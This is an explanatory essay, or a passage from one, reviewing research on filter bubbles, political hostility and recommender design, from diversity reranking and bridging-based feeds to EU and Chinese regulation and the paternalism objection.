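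The comparison groups differed too. Bail and colleagues compared people who followed the automated account with people who followed nothing new, whereas Levy mainly compared people who received more opposing news with people who received more news from their own side. Part of the difference in hostility that Levy found could therefore arise because like-minded news made people more hostile. A comparison with Levy's control group suggests that the opposing news caused most of the difference, but this comparison is less reliable because the control group's members were more likely to complete the second survey.

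No experiment has changed these features one at a time, and Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify what caused the shift. It might have come from seeing more politics of any kind, or more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities, whom the liberal account also reposted. Neither study measured whether participants would uphold their opponents' rights, so neither tested tolerance in Mutz's sense.

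Levy's experiment also found that Facebook showed participants substantially fewer posts from outlets they had just subscribed to if those outlets came from the opposing political side. Facebook's ranking held back news that people had agreed to receive, which is close to what Pariser described. Because opposing news reduced hostility, Levy infers that the algorithm may increase it. That is reasonable, but the experiment could not measure the effect of the posts Facebook left out, which might have been less welcome than the ones people saw.

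### Biased minds and biased samples

Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, differs from the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views or would make the same choices. In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Students who agreed tended to think most others would agree, and those who refused tended to think most would refuse.

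Both biases existed long before recommender systems, but a feed can lead someone who reasons well from what she sees to make similar mistakes. Half of the political posts on Marta's network lean right, but only 12% of those in her feed do. If she treats her feed as a fair sample, she will think that 88% of the network's political posts do not lean right, which is 38 percentage points too high. With a chronological feed, her estimate would be 80%, still 30 points too high because of whom she follows.

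In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) studied this kind of error apart from existing beliefs by choosing a subject on which nobody has an opinion. Participants learned to sort invented, crystal-like aliens into eight categories. The aliens differed in six features, including brightness and curvature, and grey boxes hid these features until the participant clicked on them. Dolan (2025) reports in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* that the researchers recruited 343 people online and analysed the results of 200.

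For some participants, software chose the aliens. It kept a profile of what each person tended to look at, estimating the chance that they would open a given feature as

chance of opening = (times opened + 1) / (aliens seen + 2)

Someone who had looked at brightness on eight of ten aliens and curvature on one would have a profile of 9/12, or 75%, for brightness and 2/12, or 17%, for curvature. The software used this profile to predict how many features the person would open on each of 32 possible aliens. It kept the 12 with the highest predictions and drew one at random, giving higher-ranked aliens a greater chance of selection. The researchers adapted the method from a YouTube recommender. Like engagement-based ranking, it favoured aliens likely to get more clicks, regardless of whether anyone learned the categories.

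Over 128 rounds, people who chose for themselves what to study saw the eight categories almost equally often, while those with personalised selections saw a less even mixture. The latter also opened fewer features, and Dolan reports that they narrowed their attention further as the rounds went on. In the test afterwards, they made more errors than the control group and were often highly confident when wrong, especially about categories they had rarely or never seen.

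Bahg, Day and Galdo suggest why in a related analysis. If learners assume that what they haven't seen resembles what they have, they won't notice gaps in their knowledge. Marta might similarly read a dozen posts by furious conservatives and feel sure she knows what calm ones think.

The researchers told the control group to open every feature of every alien, so its members saw a fairer selection and also learned more about each item. Their better scores therefore can't be attributed entirely to the lack of personalisation. The people who chose for themselves are a cleaner comparison for judging the software's effect on the variety of aliens, and this comparison shows that the software clearly narrowed it.

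The experiment is good evidence that selection for clicks can make people confidently wrong even when politics, flattery and earlier beliefs play no part. How far this applies to a feed depends on what other sources of information a person has. Participants could not look up the aliens elsewhere or ask a friend, while Marta has the evening news and Karl. Her feed also has years to shape her impressions, whereas the software had a single experiment. The laboratory task is most like learning about an unfamiliar subject from one app, such as when a newly diagnosed patient relies on suggested videos.

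Real users may also know that software has selected what they see. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as a general summary or as filtered to match the reader's preferences. The filtered description made people less confident in their decisions because it made them more sceptical that the information was complete. Telling people about filtering might therefore reduce overconfidence, but they would still lack the missing information, and they may doubt good reviews as readily as bad ones.

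The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment closer to social media. Jason Burton and colleagues found that personalised, engagement-based ranking led participants to form more polarised and less accurate beliefs. Burton adds that such ranking can still feel informative and satisfying. If so, users' satisfaction is a poor guide to what they have learned, as confidence was in the alien experiment.

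### Asking people about their own feeds

Some researchers study filter bubbles by asking users whether they are in one. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before a spring 2025 election. Respondents rated how well statements such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs" described them. The statements formed four scales, covering awareness of the algorithm, variety of sources, confirmation bias together with one-sidedness, and repeated engagement. None of the scales measures what respondents thought of the candidates, although the title refers to "electoral perceptions".

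People who were more aware of the algorithm also scored higher for confirmation bias, with a correlation of 0.38. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness is not enough to protect people, but people who understand ranking may also be quicker to notice that their feeds agree with them. The researchers did not compare the answers with the feeds themselves, so respondents could have misjudged how varied their feeds were. A single survey also cannot show whether a feed strengthened anyone's beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot draw causal conclusions.

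The detailed results imply that the largest group of respondents, about 52%, consists of older people with slightly below-average scores for confirmation bias and engagement. The abstract instead describes the largest group as young people with high awareness and strong confirmation bias. The researchers standardised the scores, so the groups' averages have to cancel out across the sample. That works only if the group with high scores on all four scales is the smallest, at about 7%. Some of the people in that group may just agree with most statements in a questionnaire.

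The researchers recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts, and only 6.8% of the 6,625 people who opened the survey completed it, so the percentages don't describe Romanian voters as a whole. The survey can show how these respondents saw their own feeds and which impressions tended to occur together. That could help a platform find users who feel confined by their feeds. To measure false consensus, researchers would have to ask people to guess what the public thinks and compare their guesses with a representative poll.

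### Leaving Facebook for a while

Deactivation experiments, in which researchers pay people to close their accounts for a few weeks, provide more direct evidence about separation because researchers can record what people do with the time. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had American Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These people spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news. Their policy views became less polarised, but their hostility to the other party did not fall significantly.

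A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, run by many of the same researchers, included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom left the platform for six weeks. This time the effects on hostility and differences over policy were close to zero. Leaving Facebook again seemed to reduce knowledge of general news, though it may also have reduced belief in false stories.

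People who deactivated Facebook in the 2018 experiment spent more time with friends and family, which shows that Facebook had been replacing some of that time, but not that it had been separating them from people unlike themselves. If Marta left Facebook and spent the free hour with Ana, she would be less alone, but her company would be no more varied. Deactivation also removes messages from friends, groups, event invitations and advertisements along with the ranked feed, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of personalisation.

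### Friends and neighbours from other groups

People sorted themselves offline well before feeds existed. Mutz and Martin noted that Americans choose neighbourhoods for their schools or golf courses, and seldom for their politics, but that neighbours who want the same things also vote the same way. Workplaces exposed people to more disagreement than neighbourhoods did, presumably because few employees can choose their colleagues.

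Mutz's second survey found that Americans had about as many political opponents among the people they talked to as in 1996. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether personalisation has since driven Americans away from their opponents in everyday life, and it counts against a general withdrawal. However, the survey covers only the few people with whom respondents discussed politics, and friends can go for years without discussing it. Studies that follow people's offline friendships while varying their recommendations are hard to find.

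The research also covers a narrow range of differences. Mutz, Bail and colleagues, and Levy all studied Americans divided by politics, mostly into two parties. Their findings may not apply to differences of ethnicity, religion or culture, where groups often live apart and one may have suffered violence by another.

Nejla Asimovic and colleagues did test this in a deactivation experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina. They asked some Facebook users to leave the site for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. People who left reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had expected leaving to improve attitudes. The effect seemed to depend on where people lived and whom they knew, and it was concentrated among those with few offline contacts in other groups. Facebook may have given these people more exposure to other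 groups than they had offline, or time away from it may have meant more time with people who shared their grievances. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Cyprus, they found no clear overall effect.

Meeting in person can change behaviour, though the change is sometimes limited. In a study published in 2020, the political scientist Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers in Iraq who had been displaced by the war with Islamic State to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Players from the mixed teams were more likely to be training with Muslims six months later, but they were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul. Teammates share a goal and meet every week, so even the positive result is weak evidence of what reading a stranger's post can do. Bail and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, noting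 that the earlier research on contact that gave them hope had studied people who dealt with one another directly.

Contact with other ethnic groups may also make people less willing to tolerate some kinds of speech. *Social Diversity and the Development of Political Tolerance*, a study of young people in Canada and Belgium, argues that ethnic and racial diversity in their social networks helps explain why some of them tolerate other speech they dislike but not speech that excludes minorities. A young Belgian who would ban a racist march scores as less tolerant than one who would allow it on a scale of support for disliked groups' civil liberties, even though the reason may be friendships with people the marchers want to drive out.

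## Ways to bring difference back into feeds

Most large platforms already adjust their rankings for variety, mainly to keep people from getting bored. In *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) collect the companies' reasons. Instagram wants to avoid showing several posts from the same person, TikTok to break up clusters of videos about dieting or sadness, and Spotify to help people discover new tastes. None of these companies set out to show people political views they don't share, but similar methods could do that if a platform changed what it counts as different.

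### Relevance minus repetition

A common method is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for search engines. The software picks the most relevant item first. It then fills each remaining place with the item i that has the highest value of

λ × relevance of i − (1 − λ) × highest similarity between i and any item already chosen

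The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 only relevance counts, and at 0 only novelty does.

Suppose Marta's app has three items and room for two, and λ is 0.7. A left-wing column on hospital funding has a relevance of 0.9, a conservative column on the same subject 0.6, and a sourdough video 0.5. The left-wing column goes first because it is the most relevant. The table shows how the other two compare for second place when the app measures similarity by topic and when it measures it by viewpoint. The video has no politics, so its similarity in viewpoint is set at 0.5.

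| | Similarity by topic | Score | Similarity by viewpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative column | 0.9 | 0.42 − 0.27 = 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 |
| Sourdough video | 0.1 | 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |

Ranked by relevance alone, the conservative column would have come second. Comparing items by topic puts the video there instead, so a list can cover nursing, baking and cycling while all its political items lean the same way.

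*Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes recommending articles on subjects a person already reads about but with a different slant, which it calls "pointed diversity". The software estimates a reader's slant on each subject separately, since someone can be liberal on abortion and conservative on taxes. It then recommends articles read by people who lean the other way. This method produced more pointed diversity than ordinary collaborative filtering did, but the readers were simulated, so the test can't show whether real people would open the articles. The data also gave every article the slant of its outlet, which hides differences between articles from the same outlet.

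Bengani and colleagues point out that reordering won't help if the items the software has gathered are too alike to begin with.

A feed that seems varied to the reader can also draw heavily on a few publishers. Bengani and colleagues cite a two-month audit of Apple News in which three outlets supplied over 45% of the stories in the section selected by an algorithm, compared with 24% for the top three outlets in the section selected by editors.

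### Matching a person's mix of interests

Ranking by relevance can also crowd out a person's smaller interests. In *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, Kaya and Bridge (2019) illustrate this with a user whose interests divide 60%, 30% and 10%. A short list of the most relevant items may concentrate on the largest interest and leave out the others. Calibration corrects this by matching the list's proportions to those of the person's past choices. Steck's *Calibrated Recommendations* gives the example of a Netflix viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and whose recommendations should therefore be about 70% romance and 30% action.

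The software measures how far a list departs from that mix with

mismatch = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is a category's share of the person's history and q is its share of the list. It then looks for the list with the highest value of (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × mismatch. Here a higher λ gives relevance less weight, the reverse of its role in maximal marginal relevance.

Suppose Marta's history is 60% nursing, 30% baking and 10% cycling. A list of ten posts with eight on nursing, one on baking and one on cycling has a mismatch of 0.157. The mismatch falls to 0.023 with five, four and one, and to zero with six, three and one.

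Calibration keeps a user's small interests in the feed but doesn't add unfamiliar ones. Only 4% of the political posts Marta opens lean right, so a feed calibrated to her reading would cut their share from 12% to 4%. A platform could avoid this by setting the target mix itself instead of copying it from her history, but then someone at the company would have to decide how many conservative posts she should see.

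Since March 2025, Spotify has used a version of calibration that adjusts the target to the situation, because people may want podcasts on a weekday morning and music at night. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) reports that, compared with calibration to each user's previous 90 days, this version raised the rate at which people played the podcasts they were shown by 36.6% and total listening time by 1.28%.

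The result shows that a company can gain from promoting something its data under-represent. It is weak evidence about exposure to difference, because the software learned which mix of music and podcasts a user was most likely to play. When Feijer and colleagues had the software try different mixes, those close to the user's existing habits worked better than those drawn evenly from all the possibilities, which were often too far from what people wanted.

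### Posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking orders posts by the approval they get from people who usually disagree. X uses the idea in Community Notes, which adds a reader's note to a post if people with differing views rate the note helpful. A feed that worked the same way would show a left-wing reader the conservative posts that other left-wing readers had found reasonable, instead of the ones most likely to make her reply.

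Researchers at the University of Copenhagen, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and TU Dresden tested such a feed with about 1,500 Americans. Theirs is the experiment, mentioned in "Tolerance, biased judgement and social separation", in which personalised engagement ranking made beliefs more polarised and less accurate. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, gave the design and figures in an early version, and they published the final one in April 2026. First, 497 people voted on 72 short posts about six topics, with the option to pass. Another 995 people then stated their beliefs on each topic, read three posts about it and stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned these people to one of five feeds:

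- **Random:** any three posts on the topic.
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most votes, whether up or down.
- **Personalised engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging:** the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass over, which might contain inconvenient facts.

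Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. For these, consensus was measured by how much the spread of beliefs shrank. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, so their accuracy could be checked later. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each feed and compared them. The table shows how often groups with the feed named at the top did better than groups with the feed on the left. A figure of 50% means no difference.

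| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: accuracy of the group's average | Intelligence-based: accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | | |

Bridging brought people closer together than the personalised feed did, but not as close as three random posts did. The final version, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), again reports only partial support for the claims that bridging promotes consensus and that intelligence-based ranking promotes accuracy.

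Bridging may have performed worse because the researchers defined it by an even ratio of upvotes from liberals and conservatives, which a post can have even when few people approve of it. For example, if 100 liberals and 100 conservatives vote on a post and only 5 from each group upvote it, the ratio is even, but 190 of the 200 voters disapprove.

| Post | Liberal upvotes | Conservative upvotes | Smaller number ÷ larger |
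|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable compromise | 70 | 60 | 0.86 |
| A dull remark | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| An attack on conservatives | 90 | 10 | 0.11 |

The experiment's rule would put the dull remark first. Ranking posts by the smaller of their two numbers would put the compromise first, with a score of 60, and might have worked better.

The comparison between the two engagement feeds also has a flaw. One counted everybody's upvotes and downvotes, while the other counted only upvotes from the reader's own side, so the personalised feed's poor results may have come partly from leaving out downvotes. The researchers also drew all the groups for each feed from the same 200 or so people. Drawing thousands of groups does not make up for having so few people, because a chance difference between two feeds would show up in most of the comparisons.

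Agreement is also not always desirable. Burton and colleagues give the example of forecasting sea-level rise, where a society that agreed on the wrong answer would be worse off than one whose differing guesses averaged out to the right one. Bridging could also bury a small minority's demands if neither large party likes them. Chander similarly feared that shared media would mostly carry the majority's experiences.

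In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen says an algorithm that improves discussion has little value if people leave the platform. The experiment could not test whether people would leave, because the researchers paid participants to read whatever they were shown.

### Strangers chosen at random

A simpler idea is to mix in some people the user did not choose. *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* (University of Rochester, February 2026) reports that more randomness can weaken echo chambers and make users more open to differing views. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024), reports more modest results.

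In each of five rounds, 163 Americans rated statements about spending on climate change on a seven-point scale, read three other people's answers and could then change their own. They then chose whom to follow in the next round. One group got suggestions of people with similar answers and saw the answers of those they followed. The other group got random suggestions, and only one of the three people whose answers they saw each round was someone they had chosen.

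People changed their answers 27% of the time in the random group and 23% in the similar group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, those who changed tended to move towards the answers they had read. This suggests that people can be swayed by those who disagree with them, but not that randomness makes them less rigid.

The random group followed people with more varied opinions, on average 1.55 points away from their own view, compared with 1.20 in the similar group. Part of this increase was inevitable, because the random group had more dissimilar people to choose from. The people they saw but did not follow were 2.10 points away, so they still preferred people like themselves.

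The setting was also much calmer than X. Proma and colleagues kept participants anonymous, asked them to explain every answer and did not allow replies, so participants could not start the kind of argument that pushes a commentator up Marta's feed. Each session lasted about an hour.

A platform could let people browse strangers' recommendations when they are curious, without mixing those recommendations into their own feeds. *OtherTube* (2022) presents a design that does this for YouTube, so that people can find new videos and reflect on how limited their own recommendations are.

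### Letting users adjust the feed

Another approach is to show people what the software has inferred about them and let them correct it. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested this with 102 Americans recruited in late 2021 (*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, 2024). Each participant voted 30 articles up or down. Half could also open a page showing the average slant of their recommendations on 11 subjects, from abortion to trade, with sliders to change the slant and amount of news on each subject.

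The researchers scored each article from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) and measured extremeness as the average distance from zero. Extremeness fell by 0.20 among people with sliders and by 0.08 among those without. Users whose recommendations started out fairly or very extreme used the sliders to move towards the centre. Those who started with the least extreme news moved slightly away from it, by 0.15 points, while similar users without sliders became slightly more moderate.

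The variety of views shrank in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an equal share of all five slants, it fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, so the sliders made little difference to this overall. News can become more moderate and less varied at the same time. For example, if Marta's list were half very liberal and half very conservative, its extremeness would be 2 and its variety 0.43. If she dragged every slider to the centre and got only centrist articles, both would fall to zero.

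The differences between the groups are tentative, because none of these differences met the stricter standard that Liu and colleagues used to account for testing several hypotheses. The overall fall in variety in each group did meet it.

The clearest benefit was awareness. People without sliders said they had seen a variety of political views, but many changed their minds when the researchers showed them a chart of what they had actually seen. Those with sliders felt they had learned more about how recommendations work, though they enjoyed the system less.

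Sliders limit people to the categories that a designer thought of. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users of the social network Bluesky describe a feed in their own words. They say what the feed is for, pick its sources, write instructions about what to include or leave out, and set priorities for the ranking. Marta could ask for calm conservatives who know about hospitals, which no engagement-based feed would infer from her behaviour, but she could also use the tool to exclude conservatives entirely.

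### What the law requires

European law gives people information about recommender systems and some choice over them, but it does not require varied feeds. The main law is the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the first very large platforms and search engines since August 2023 and to other platforms since February 2024. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of the Act's articles are most relevant to feeds.

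| Article | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main criteria behind recommendations. If users have several options, let them switch easily at any time |
| 34 | Very large services | Assess risks at least once a year, including risks to media pluralism, public debate and elections, and consider the part recommender systems play |
| 35 | Very large services | Take reasonable and effective steps against those risks, which can include changing recommender systems |
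| 38 | Very large services | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user |

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling, comes closest to a remedy for filter bubbles. But a platform can comply by showing everyone the same popular posts. A chronological feed would also comply, and would raise the share of right-leaning posts that Marta sees from 12% to 20%. In experiments, however, switching people to chronological feeds had little effect on their political views. Articles 34 and 35 could justify broader changes, but they leave companies to propose the measures and set no required amount of opposing content.

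A Dutch case showed how a company can offer a choice and still make it hard to use. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but the apps switched back to the profiled feed after users closed and reopened them. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to save the choice made by users in the Netherlands and make the option easier to find. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. This was a provisional ruling in urgent proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

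China regulates the content of recommendations more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the labels that describe their interests. They also encourage companies to remove repetitive content and space out similar items. From November 2024 to February 2025, the internet regulator and three other agencies ran a campaign against several abuses of algorithms, including information cocoons, and told platforms to stop pushing highly uniform content.

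The 2022 rules also require platforms to give prominence to content that reflects "mainstream values". A Chinese feed could therefore satisfy the regulator by mixing food, travel and science while the state restricts the range of political opinion. Here too, a feed can vary in topic without varying in viewpoint, but in this case the state decides which viewpoints are available.

### Is it paternalistic to choose variety for people?

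Marta has not asked to see more from conservatives. If an app's designers show her more because they think it is good for her, they override her judgement about what to read. Doing this secretly would be worse, because she could not object to a change she did not know about. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, support designing for variety but ask when nudging people towards it becomes manipulation.

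Defenders of such designs can argue that no feed is neutral. X already counts a reply ten times as much as a like, and it didn't ask Marta first. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes the existing feed is simply what users want. But it shows only that X's current choices need a justification too, and adding conservative posts still needs its own.

A better reply is that people may want variety even if their engagement doesn't show it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) starts from the observation that what drives engagement often differs from what users value. If Marta would like to understand Karl but keeps clicking on people who insult him, a broader feed would serve her own aims. Helberger and colleagues consider a feed that keeps people from what they actually want a kind of market failure, and argue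 that correcting it increases people's autonomy.

The evidence that people want to see opposing political views is mixed, though. Leung and Urminsky's participants found broader search results just as useful as narrow ones, but they were searching on subjects like ageing. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the tweets people said they wanted, the feeds contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The people who could adjust their own news with sliders also saw a smaller range of views. Giving users what they say they want would therefore expose some people to more difference and others to less.

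Sunstein's argument avoids the charge of paternalism because it is about what citizens owe one another. A hospital that makes staff wear masks to protect patients is not being paternalistic, since the rule is not for the staff's own good. If seeing opposing views made people better fellow citizens, a platform might have a similar reason to show them. But such measures are justified only if they work, and the benefits of opposing content are small and uneven. In the German news experiment, politically balanced news made moderates less hostile to the other side but made people with extreme views more hostile.

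People who want variety for the sake of democracy also disagree about what kind. Helberger and colleagues distinguish a deliberative view, in which citizens should hear each other's reasons and look for compromise, from an adversarial one, in which democracy depends on challenges to the powerful. Bridging suits the deliberative view, but it would push down many of the minority voices and controversial opinions that should get more space on the adversarial view. A platform that imposed either kind of feed on everyone would be choosing between these views on its users' behalf.

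The objection that this is paternalistic is much weaker if users keep the final say. Carbonell and Goldstein wanted searchers to set λ themselves, low to survey a subject and high to focus on part of it. But people with the narrowest feeds may be the least likely to use such a control. A platform could reach more of them by making the broader feed the default, telling users what it has changed and letting them switch it off. Marta would then see some calm conservatives in her feed unless she switched the broader feed off, and the app would have to keep that setting.
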